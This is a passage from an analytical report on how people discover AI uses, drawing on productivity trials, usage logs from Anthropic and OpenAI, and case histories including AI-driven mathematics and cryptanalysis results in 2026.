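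### Why refusal to work without AI biases a trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By February 2026 it no longer trusted the results. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR's (2026) estimates are below, with the 2025 result for comparison.

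| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

These figures suggest AI had begun to save time, though both later confidence intervals include zero. METR believes the real saving was probably larger, because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial.

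When METR asked, 30% to 50% of the developers admitted to keeping some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks can make the measured time savings too small. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts the time by 10% on six of them and by half on the other four. AI then reduces the total from 20 hours to 14.8, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps the four tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of 10%.

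Losing participants altogether has a similar effect. The developers most likely to refuse to take part are those who expect the most from AI, and if they are right, the average benefit measured among those who remain is too low. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to put up with the inconvenience.

Two further problems arose after the coin flip. Developers were less likely to finish tasks when AI was forbidden, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the longest ones, the average time without AI would look too short. Developers also struggled to record their time when they started an AI agent on one job and worked on another while they waited. Counting the same hour towards both jobs would make AI appear slower than it is.

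This reasoning assumes that developers can tell roughly which tasks AI will speed up, and the 2025 trial is a reason to doubt it. If they cannot, the tasks they withheld would be no different from the rest, and withholding them would not bias the result. TFD (2026), an outside analyst, checked this with METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6% over all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So developers seem to have had some idea of where AI helped, even if they were poor at forecasting how much. That supports METR's view of the direction of the bias, but its size remains unknown because developers may have withheld the tasks they expected AI to speed up most.

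One way around refusal is to give everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had them all speed up a script for training a model. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as the other group got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't withhold tasks, because the researchers chose the task. But for the same reason, the pilot can't show whether participants would have found a good use for Fable 5 themselves, and it measures only one model's advantage over another on a single task.

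### Helping firms look for uses

All these trials began with a task, but a company founder usually has to work out which parts of the business AI could improve. Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning call this the "mapping problem". Their March 2026 working paper, *Mapping AI into Production*, describes a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups.

All the startups took part in a three-month online programme run by the business school INSEAD and received its standard training. The treated firms also received information about how other companies had reorganised production around AI. In a post quoted in Infinity Compliance's *Startups that solved AI mapping problem generated 1.9x higher revenue, study finds*, Hyunjin Kim said the aim was to push firms beyond "obvious AI use cases" such as email and chatbots.

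The treated startups found 44% more uses for AI than the other firms, mostly in product development and strategy. Their revenue was also 1.9 times as high, according to the title of Infinity Compliance's article.

This is unusually direct evidence that ignorance limits the use of AI. Both groups had access to the same models and the same basic training. If the models had been incapable of the extra work, or if lawyers or customers had prevented it, hearing about other companies should have made little difference. At least for the additional uses, the firms had lacked only guidance on where to apply AI.

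The revenue result is harder to interpret. A company that hears how others have reorganised might copy their pricing or hiring as well as their use of AI, so some of the extra revenue may come from those changes. Startup revenue also tends to vary widely between firms, so a few fast-growing ones can shift the average a lot. The number of AI uses is closer to what the treatment was meant to change, though a higher number is not always better, because a firm may abandon some of the uses it tries.

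Nielsen concludes in *Redesigning Workflows for AI* that profiting from AI depends mainly on redesigning work, not on access or skill in prompting. The trial can't support that comparison, because both groups had access and training. It shows that case studies help firms that already have both, but a firm with neither might gain more from a subscription and an afternoon of training than from case studies.

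Giving firms AI without such examples has sometimes had little measurable effect. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes a field experiment in Kenya that gave randomly chosen small-business owners a GPT-4-based assistant for business advice. The researchers did not detect an average effect on business performance. The lack of examples may not explain the difference in results between these owners and the startups, because the owners also ran different kinds of business and had an older model. An average near zero can also result from gains for some owners and losses for others. A trial that gave some firms the assistant alone, and others the assistant with worked examples from similar businesses, would better test whether the examples help.

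Ideas also spread easily among startups. A founder who hears about a new way to test product designs can try it the next morning, while a bank might need approval from its security, legal and purchasing departments. A bank could therefore learn just as much from the same examples but change much less. The trial also doesn't establish how firms discover new uses. Some of the treated firms may have adapted what they had heard, while others may have searched more widely and found something new. This difference hardly matters for one startup's revenue, but examples from other companies can only spread uses that somebody has already discovered.

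### Tasks that no trial includes

An experiment has to define its tasks or outcomes in advance, which tends to favour work that is easy to describe. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and employment, found that over 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. The review classes a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of four features: how much knowledge it requires, how unclear its goals are, how much it depends on other tasks, and how much context it needs. By that standard, writing a product description is simple and reorganising a supply chain is complex.

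The review reports typical productivity gains of 20% to 60% in controlled experiments and 15% to 30% in field experiments. The choice of tasks could explain part of the difference. Researchers measuring a tool's effect naturally pick tasks someone might use it for, while an ordinary working day also includes tasks where it is useless. A firm that multiplied its wage bill by the figure from controlled experiments would be assuming that all its work resembled the tasks in them.

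Comparing times also misses work that people take on only because they have AI. Some of METR's developers said that they now attempted different kinds of tasks that suited the tools. Suppose a programmer has put up with a clumsy reporting system because replacing it would take a month, then replaces it in two days with an agent. No figure for the time saved would be accurate, because the programmer would not have done the task without AI. Counting the full month would exaggerate the benefit, since nobody thought the job was worth a month, but leaving the task out would treat a useful discovery as worth nothing. Counting uses, as the startup trial did, avoids this problem but gives no common measure of their value.

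Like other published research, these experiments lag behind the newest models. METR published its first developer trial only a month after it finished collecting data, but by August 2025 it was already testing newer tools. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that most experiments used a version of GPT or a specialised application, and few used Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek. Even a recent estimate may therefore not apply to the product a firm has bought.

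Findings about people's judgement may stay accurate longer than estimates of speed. A newer model could easily turn a 19% slowdown into a saving without making developers any better at telling which jobs it had helped with. But Vafa and colleagues point out that judgement can also change as people gain experience with language models. To measure that change, researchers would have to ask users the same questions every year and record their forecasts for each task before the users see the result.

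## What usage logs show about how people find uses

AI companies' usage logs show what people choose to do with models outside experiments, which can include uses no researcher thought to test. Anthropic began publishing its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, in February 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, 2025).

### Counting conversations that nobody reads

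For these studies, Claude reads users' conversations and Anthropic's staff do not. It does this through a tool first called Clio and now called Anthropic Insights. The tool can work from the bottom up, by summarising conversations and grouping similar summaries, which can reveal topics nobody was looking for. Anthropic contrasts this with top-down methods, which require researchers to know in advance what to look for. For the Economic Index, Claude also takes a more top-down approach, matching each conversation to a task in the O\*NET catalogue and answering set questions, such as how long the job would take a person working alone and whether Claude succeeded.

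To protect privacy, the tool drops any O\*NET task with fewer than 15 conversations or five user accounts, and any bottom-up group with fewer than 500 conversations or 250 accounts (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*). This also removes rare uses, which include every new use at first.

To check the labels, Appel and colleagues compared some of Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations that users had submitted with feedback. Those conversations are not typical, and the researchers claim only that the measures point in the right direction. For some questions, including whether a task succeeded, Claude's answers matched the human's better with a simple prompt than with a detailed one.

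### Is use becoming more varied?

For the March edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat product, and a million records from its API, through which other software sends requests to Claude, all from 5–12 February. The ten most common O\*NET tasks' share of Claude.ai conversations rose from 21% in January 2025 to 23% in August and 24% in November, then fell to 19% in the February sample.

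The fall might mean that people are finding new uses, but it can also happen when old uses move to another product. If 24 out of 100 conversations concern the ten most common tasks and six of those move, the share drops to 18 out of 94, or 19%, without anyone trying anything new. Anthropic thinks some of this happened as programmers moved from the chat window to Claude Code, its coding agent, which sends its requests through the API. The published figures only partly fit this explanation. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 34% of Claude.ai conversations in November and 35% in February, so their overall share did not fall between the two samples, although Anthropic reports that it has fallen since August.

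The mix of users and purposes changed too. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up. When newcomers ask about sports results and home repairs, overall use becomes more varied even if each person sticks to the same few uses.

Bottom-up grouping gives better evidence that particular uses are spreading. Two kinds of API work at least doubled their share in three months. One was sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, and the other was monitoring financial markets and proposing trades. But this shows only that more people or programs were using Claude for these jobs, and somebody may have thought of using it for them long before.

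### Has discovery slowed down?

Anthropic also keeps a running list of the O\*NET tasks that have appeared in its samples. In the index's first report, 36% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks on the list. By November 2025 the figure was 49%, and the February sample barely changed it, because almost every task in that sample had appeared before.

The count had risen by 13 points in less than a year, or roughly four points a quarter, so a quarter with almost no increase is a clear slowdown. It doesn't prove that people have nearly stopped finding new work for Claude, because a running count can rise and then level off without any change in what people do. Suppose that people steadily use Claude for a certain task in 12 of every million conversations. By chance, the task will reach the 15-conversation minimum in about 23% of samples, and it has a 64% chance of doing so in at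 least one of four samples. The first few samples therefore add many such tasks to the list, and later ones add fewer. This effect may account for some of the earlier growth and some of the slowdown.

People also can't properly add every O\*NET task to the list by experimenting with a chatbot, because many tasks require hands or physical presence, such as managing a classroom or operating laboratory equipment. Tasks already on the list may be there only because of a loose match. Appel and colleagues mention conversations that Claude matched to a teacher giving a lecture, where it is unclear whether the teacher spent any less time lecturing.

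The greatest difficulty is that O\*NET describes work as people already did it. Suppose someone who cannot program uses Claude to build an app that tracks a parent's medicines. The labelling model would probably match the conversation to a software developer's task that has been listed since the first report, so the count would stay the same. Broad entries also hide changes in scale. Appel and colleagues point out that a "debugging" task could mean repairing one small function or reorganising a company's whole codebase. People who moved from the first to the second would have found a far more valuable use, but the task label would not change.

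Broader categories hide more of the differences in how people use AI. The Harvard economist David Deming, who worked with OpenAI on a study of ChatGPT, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the same general activities top the list in nearly every occupation. A nurse and an accountant who use AI in completely different ways can therefore look alike in the data.

The count also doesn't reflect how much each task matters. Users have brought Claude only two of the nine tasks (22%) that O\*NET lists for data entry workers, so the occupation falls just short of the 25% threshold for inclusion in the 49%. Yet one of those two tasks, reading and entering data from source documents, takes up most of the working day, and Claude usually does it well. Microbiologists are well above the threshold because users have brought Claude half of their tasks, but their most time-consuming work is hands-on laboratory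 research.

The flat figure is therefore decent evidence that few of the old tasks Claude can do are still missing from the logs, at least among those common enough to pass the privacy filter, but it tells us little about new uses, because most of them would be classified under old tasks. A better test would group conversations by similarity, using samples of equal size, and count the groups with no close match in any earlier sample. Anthropic has the data to run this test, though the test would still miss uses too rare to pass the filter.

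In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) added a label for what each conversation produced. Claude sorted the outputs into more than 30 types, and the most common were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). These labels separate the medicine app from a repaired line of code, which O\*NET might not. But the list of output types is also fixed in advance, so the medicine app would be in the same category as every other app.

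### Do people get better with experience?

Anthropic's March report also found that conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often for people who had signed up at least six months earlier than for everyone else. Anthropic's summary describes this as a 10% higher success rate, but 5 points would be a 10% increase only if newer users succeeded about half the time, and the average on Claude.ai in November was 67%.

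Longer-standing users might bring different work, so Anthropic also compared people doing the same narrow task, such as financial analysis and valuation of particular companies. The difference fell to about 3 points. After Anthropic also controlled for the model, the country and whether the use was for work, study or personal purposes, the difference was about 4 points.

The drop from 5 points to 3 implies that experienced users tend to choose tasks that go well, as we would expect from people who have learned where the model is reliable. They do not seem to do this by choosing simple work. Their prompts take more years of schooling to understand, and in the November data, tasks with college-level prompts succeeded slightly less often than tasks with prompts below high-school level (66% compared with 70%). Controlling for the task removes this possible skill at choosing tasks from the estimate,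 along with the unwanted differences between users.

The remaining 3 or 4 points may come from better prompting. Experienced users more often work through a problem with Claude in several rounds, and less often hand over a whole job in one instruction. But the same gap can appear without anyone improving, if less successful users are more likely to leave. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half of them succeed in 75% of their conversations and the other half in only 60%, perhaps because they explain themselves less clearly. A new group like this averages 67.5%. Within six months, five people from the more successful half and 35 from the other half give up on Claude. The 60 who stay average 71.25%, nearly 4 points more than a new group. Controlling for task or country would not remove this effect, because the people who left are missing from the data.

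Early users may also have been different from the start. The schooling needed to understand a prompt rises by almost a year for every year since the user signed up. A year of using a chatbot is unlikely to have that effect, so much of the rise probably reflects who joined early, and the same may be true of the success gap. Anthropic acknowledges both problems but still considers learning a likely explanation. Its comparisons rule out the simplest alternative, that experienced users just bring different kinds of tasks.

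The measure of success is also uncertain, because Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded. It could see the exchange but not what happened afterward, such as whether a valuation later turned out to be wrong. If Claude overrates long, cooperative conversations, experienced users will look more successful than they are. The Center for AI Safety found that automated judges were too lenient on freelance projects.

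Following the same people over time, and counting those who leave, would help to separate the effect of learning from the effect of some people leaving. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* does part of this by tracking groups of people who signed up at the same time. These groups became more active over the following months, which OpenAI attributes to better models and to people discovering new uses. Comparing each group with its own past rules out differences between early and late adopters as the cause. But the models improved over the same months, and people could also have been doing more of what they already did.

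Users also have to learn which model to choose. Anthropic's paying customers could pick Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, or a cheaper one. They chose Opus more often for higher-wage work, but only slightly. Opus's share of use rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai for each additional $10 in a task's hourly wage, and by 2.8 points on the API, where programmers can set the model for each job. At that rate, an $80-an-hour task on Claude.ai would go to Opus 6 points more often than a $40 one. Many people may not know when the stronger model would help, or the cheaper one may be good enough for most of their work.

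### Why success in the logs is not a measure of ability

In tests such as METR's, models fail more often on longer tasks. Appel and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the November logs, using Claude's estimates of how long each task would take a person. On the API, success fell from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. METR's time horizon at 50% success was two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about five hours for Opus 4.5, which came out after the sample period.

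Success on Claude.ai fell much more slowly as tasks got longer. Extrapolating the line would put the 50% point at about 19 hours, assuming the slope stays the same at lengths where there may be little data. That figure describes a person and a model working together, because chat users can correct Claude at each turn and break a long job into short steps. Each API record, by contrast, contains a single request and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session.

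Both results, like OpenAI's figures for its coding agents, depend on which tasks users choose to hand over. Suppose a model succeeds at 70% of the leases a lawyer gives it, and a better version would succeed at 90%. If the lawyer then starts giving it merger agreements too, overall success may fall back to 70%. Success rates in logs could therefore stay flat for years while models improve and people find harder and more valuable uses for them.

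### ChatGPT, and the gap between typical and heavy users

Logs from different companies also show different patterns of use. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used automated labels to study consumer conversations from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to July 2025. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Programming was only a small share, whereas Claude's logs alone would suggest that AI is mainly a programming tool. Non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total, although the number of work messages also increased. The study leaves out business subscriptions, so it understates use at work.

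OpenAI also sorted the messages by purpose. People were asking for information or advice in 49% of them, wanted a piece of work done in 40%, and were reflecting or playing in the other 11%. The share asking for information or advice was growing. Sorting these requests into O\*NET categories would miss much of their value, because a manager who asks whether to accept a contract may make a better decision without getting a document.

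In OpenAI's January 2026 comparison, heavy ChatGPT users used seven times as much reasoning as typical subscribers overall and almost three times as much per message. If the two ratios describe roughly the same people, heavy users send more than twice as many messages and ask harder questions. According to OpenAI, its own employees averaged 15 times as much reasoning as the typical subscriber, excluding their use of Codex, its coding agent.

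OpenAI's staff probably know better than anyone what the models can do, and the 15 may partly reflect that knowledge. But they also do unusually technical work, pay nothing for access and have colleagues who built the product. The typical subscriber might know exactly what ChatGPT can do but have no problem that requires long reasoning. The comparison also excludes non-subscribers, including people who would benefit most from learning what the model can do.

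The gap is wider among companies. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, from August 2026, ranks business customers each month by how many tokens they generate per active user. Tokens are the fragments of words that models produce. The top tenth of firms generated 2.6 times as many per user as firms in the middle in January, and 8.3 times as many by June. Both groups had access to the same models, so a difference in the models' abilities cannot explain this. In an earlier edition, OpenAI calculated that the number of messages accounted for only 36% of the gap and deeper use for most of the rest.

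Much of the recent increase probably comes from agents, which can produce far more tokens than a chat because they carry out many steps for each instruction. By June, Codex accounted for 64% of the tokens that business customers generated in Codex and ChatGPT combined. If one firm moves a job from chat to an agent and another does not, the gap in their token use grows even if their results are equally good. OpenAI calls tokens an imperfect measure of value, since a short answer can be worth much more than a long one.

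Agents have spread to new kinds of worker. From February to June, the number of people using Codex each week grew 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in sales, compared with fivefold among engineers. Large multiples are easier to reach from a small base, and OpenAI does not publish the starting numbers. It is also unclear whether the lawyers discovered an ability Codex already had or Codex became good enough for them in those months. OpenAI mentions improvements in the models' training for office work, which would support the second explanation.

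### What never reaches the logs

Usage logs capture some failed attempts to find a use for AI, but not what happens as a result. If a lawyer tries Claude on an indemnity clause, gets a bad answer and closes the window, the sample may include that conversation but not the hundred later clauses the lawyer handles without AI. People caught in Gans's abstention trap leave no record of the tasks they avoid giving to AI, and people who have never tried AI leave no record at all. The logs alone cannot show whether a task is missing because Claude can't do it or because nobody has thought to try it.

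Anthropic examined 207,049 scientific research sessions and found that data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions in its chat product and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. It estimated that researchers spend only 27.6% of their time on data analysis, and scientists in a survey rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. The session counts are consistent with three explanations: Claude may be worse at generating ideas, scientists may not have realised how good it is at this, or they may want to keep that part of the work for themselves.

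Each company's logs also cover only its own products. A programmer who switches from Claude to ChatGPT disappears from Anthropic's data, as does one who gives up on AI. Even within one company, switching products can greatly change the logged usage. The median chat that produced a blog post or article involved 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained a single human prompt. Counting messages would make the chat users look like heavier users of AI, although the Claude Code users had handed over more of the work.

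The logs do not show what people did with the result either. A marketing team might publish Claude's draft, rewrite it completely or discard it, and the logs would record the same marketing conversation in each case. Asking users can partly fill this gap. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to samples of their sessions, and found that they believed AI could do a larger share of their work than the usage data for their occupations suggests. People may be knowingly leaving abilities unused, but the difference could also have other causes. The survey reached heavier users, and few people do every task that O\*NET lists for their occupation, so a person's actual job may contain a larger share of suitable tasks than the full list does. The survey also did not test whether people's beliefs about AI were right.

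Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. In Guo's article *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the computer scientist Anka Reuel says of the companies' data, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, a public collection of real conversations with AI models. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research institutions design their own studies of Claude use, which it believes no AI company had done before. The institutions chose their own questions, but they used Anthropic's tool, so their results still depended on Claude's labels.

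## Case histories: uses that developers did not plan

A new use appears in usage logs only after enough people have adopted it for it to pass a privacy filter, so the logs contain little about how anyone first thought of it. Accounts of individual discoveries provide some of that information.

### Why users find what developers miss

The economist Eric von Hippel spent decades documenting products that users, rather than manufacturers, had invented or improved. He argued in a 1994 paper that information can be "sticky", meaning that it is hard to transfer from the person who has it to someone else who could use it. A lease clerk may know that one landlord always hides the break clause in the third schedule, and that the partners want such clauses in a table with the dates first. The clerk could hardly write all of this down for a software company, and the company wouldn't know to ask. It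 is easier for the clerk to learn a little about the software than for the company to learn the clerk's job. Von Hippel expected new uses to come especially from "lead users", who have a need months or years before most of the market does and would gain a lot from meeting it.

In *Inside the Black Box* (1982), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that some properties of a product emerge only in long use. Aircraft makers could not predict from the design how often a jet engine would need an overhaul, so they and the airlines learned it over years of service. Rosenberg called this "learning by using".

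A general-purpose model strengthens both effects. The maker of a lease-management program can hire a few property lawyers, but a language model has potential users in every occupation, and no developer can employ experts in all of them. The model also acquires its abilities in training, so the developer has no specification that lists them. And a user can try an idea by typing a sentence, whereas many of von Hippel's inventors had to build a prototype.

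If this account is right, developers should be best at foreseeing uses in programming, and uses in other kinds of work should surprise them more. AI companies employ many programmers, who are lead users of coding tools and work beside the people who build them.

### Five uses and how people found them

Coding doesn't fit that prediction well, because it began as a surprise. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020 as a model for producing text. In July the entrepreneur Sharif Shameem posted a demonstration in which GPT-3, after seeing two examples, turned plain-English descriptions of web pages into code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI's researchers had also noticed that GPT-3 could write simple programs from short descriptions, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so. OpenAI then trained a model called Codex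 on public code (its later coding agent reuses the name). Codex solved 28.8% of a new set of programming problems, while GPT-3 solved none.

GPT-3's ability worked in Shameem's narrow setup but was close to useless outside it. The early experiments were valuable mainly because they suggested what to train for next, and GPT-3 lacked most of the skill that programmers later paid for. Chen and colleagues credit OpenAI's own investigation, so it isn't clear whether the users' demonstrations influenced the company.

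ChatGPT is the best-known case of a product that surprised its developer. OpenAI wrote in January 2026 that it had been "shocked" by how fast people adopted ChatGPT and by the creative ways they used it, and that it now designs products so that people can use them in ways it did not anticipate. This is also the least informative case, because OpenAI gave no example of a use it had failed to foresee.

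Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent for programmers, in early 2025. In January 2026 it announced Cowork, a version for people who don't program, and explained that developers had used Claude Code for coding, as expected, and had then quickly begun using it for almost everything else. An agent that can open files, run commands and correct its own mistakes is useful for sorting receipts as well as for fixing bugs. Programmers found this out because they already had the tool and were comfortable with a command line. Cowork gave other people a new interface to an ability that already existed. They hadn't used it before partly because they didn't know about it and partly because the tool didn't look as if it was meant for them.

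Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, found that Claude could make progress on the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it governs how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in *Q* (2026), a note on how much AI has accelerated discovery, Sumner had by August 2026 told an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematics to the model. The model raised the share of the function's zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, but did not prove it. In November another employee, Levent Alpöge, proved the full hypothesis with internal Claude models.

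Von Hippel's theory doesn't explain this case, because Sumner had no sticky knowledge to contribute. He made a request that a specialist might have thought silly, at a company where asking was easy. *Q* cautions that in such stories a generic prompt can hide expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model or checking the answer.

The fifth case is unusually well documented, because Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) prints the researcher's prompts, including typing errors. The target was a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to gauge its safety margin. The researcher built a scaffold for Claude Mythos Preview and asked the model for a better attack than any published. After the first runs, the model reported that "there's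 nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. The researcher replied that models tend to think this is impossible and so don't try. Claude then rewrote its scaffold to search for new ideas and found some that helped attack the six-round version.

The researcher next asked for an attack on seven rounds, and over three days sent only three more substantive messages, each telling the model to keep the target and aim higher. The resulting attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one of its type, though still far too slow to use. The model was the same before and after, so persistence and money, rather than a better model, can explain the change. The work took a billion tokens of output and cost roughly $100,000. The episode is also a reason to distrust a model's own assessment that it can't do a task.

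### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is the hardest field in which to tell a new ability from an old one that people found late, because so many open problems were solved so quickly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months. The previous record for a single year was four, and fewer than 32 were solved in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

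These problems were published before the first language model, so people could in principle have tried each new model on them. The wave could mean either that the models had become good enough or that mathematicians had started to try them. Both happened at about the same time. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone then began playing around with them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). They had been in something like Gans's abstention trap, and the models' public success on other problems got them out. But the models they tried in 2026 were also much better than those they had given up on.

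Some of the early results look like neglected opportunities. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes many of the ones AI solved as obscure questions that people had forgotten until the website revived them. The solutions were often straightforward variations on well-known techniques. The site's "open" label was also unreliable. It changed 111 problems from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that people had solved some of these years earlier. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it adds to the count of solved problems without any advance in mathematical ability.

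Bloom makes an exception for three of the AI solutions, including the one to the unit distance problem. The problem is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős posed it in 1946, and mathematicians had not neglected it. For most of the time since, they believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 (OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* gives the history).

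*AI for mathematics* (Dahlgren, 2026) reports that Epoch AI published a set of open problems in February 2026, and that by late March researchers had obtained solutions to one of them, about hypergraphs, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Three rival models could all solve it, which suggests the ability was common by then and somebody only had to ask. But all three belonged to the same generation, so it is equally possible that models had just become good enough.

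Judging how strong the models are requires knowing how many problems they failed on. When OpenAI announced ten major results in August, each costing under $2,000, Willison (2026) remarked that it had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Better figures came in the autumn. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined OpenAI's October release, in which an internal model produced 372 results from about 4,000 problems. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew 200 conjectures at random from recent papers and gave them to three GPT models in turn. Adamczewski and Bloom picked the Erdős problems they considered hardest and most interesting and tested five AI systems on all of them, with a budget of $300 per problem.

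| Test | Problems | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Jenne and colleagues | 200 random conjectures, mostly published since February 2026 | 125 proposed solutions, of which about 105 passed a model's review |
| Leech and colleagues on OpenAI's release | About 4,000 major open problems | 372 results, about 234 of them full solutions |
| Adamczewski and Bloom | 68 Erdős problems chosen for difficulty and interest | 2 solved by GPT-6 Astra, none by the other four systems |

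Success rates range from over half down to 3%, mainly because the problems differ. A conjecture posed in March may have had no serious attempt by June. Jenne and colleagues found that about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two rounds that passed review were "off-the-shelf", meaning they would have been on a specialist's standard list of things to try. Some refuted only the wording of a conjecture. For example, one answer to a number theory conjecture was the trivial group, the simplest group, which the people who posed it probably assumed they had excluded.

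The choice of problems also affects how often the solution is a counterexample. Counterexamples made up 56% of the proposed solutions in the random sample but 21% of OpenAI's results. In djbinder's count of the 300 most-discussed problems, they were about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The popular idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples may come from looking at recent conjectures, which include many false ones that nobody has checked yet.

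OpenAI's release is the best evidence that better models drove much of the wave. The company says that a single agent produced almost all of the 372 results from a single prompt, with about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation for each (Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026)). Anyone with an earlier model could have tried a method that simple. In mid-August, eight weeks before the release, the mathematician Timothy Gowers still argued that models were not better than people at every aspect of mathematics, because models that good and that fast would have produced many more results (Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*). People probably did not become that much more willing to ask over a summer, although OpenAI may have become more willing to spend.

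### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. Some of its designers work at Leiden University, whose *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes the scheme as experimental. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview had found in 60 hours for about $100,000. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas.

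HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of recognising when two lattices, or regular grids of points in many dimensions, are the same grid seen from different angles. Researchers had already shown that anyone who could efficiently find a certain hidden symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but they had not established whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Mythos found one, which cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended, which removes much of the reason for choosing HAWK.

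One of the two AI workers that developed the idea had at first rejected it as infeasible. If Anthropic had run only that worker, the search might have ended with that rejection.

The attack used no fundamentally new mathematics. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes it as a much more thorough application of tools that the field already had. Earlier models may still have been unable to combine those tools over 60 hours of work. Anthropic says that a year earlier its models could not break even the most basic ciphers, but it does not report testing any of those models on HAWK.

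### How to tell an old ability from a new one

To find out whether an older model could already do the same task, researchers can test it using the method people have since learned. For example, they could take 100 problems and test both an older and a newer model with both the older and the newer method.

| | Older method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 4 solved | 20 solved |
| Newer model | 25 solved | 60 solved |

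The older model could have solved 16 of these problems (20 − 4) all along, but nobody knew how to get it to do so. The other 40 of the 56 problems gained required the newer model. If the model is changed before the method, the split is instead 21 for the model and 35 for the method, because the newer model makes better use of the method. No single percentage of the gain is due to better models, so a study should report all four figures.

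"Method" has to mean the setup, including the prompts, tools, number of agents and budget. Telling an older model to look for a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would give away the discovery. Even telling it that a conjecture is false keeps it from spending half its effort trying to prove it. The model also needs many attempts, because a model that succeeds 2% of the time has only a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. Contamination is easier to avoid than usual, because an older model finished training before anyone published the solution and only has to be kept off the internet.

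HAWK would suit such a test well because researchers could settle whether a model's attack works by checking whether it recovers the key of a weakened version within hours. The AES attack would be a poor choice in that respect, since two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

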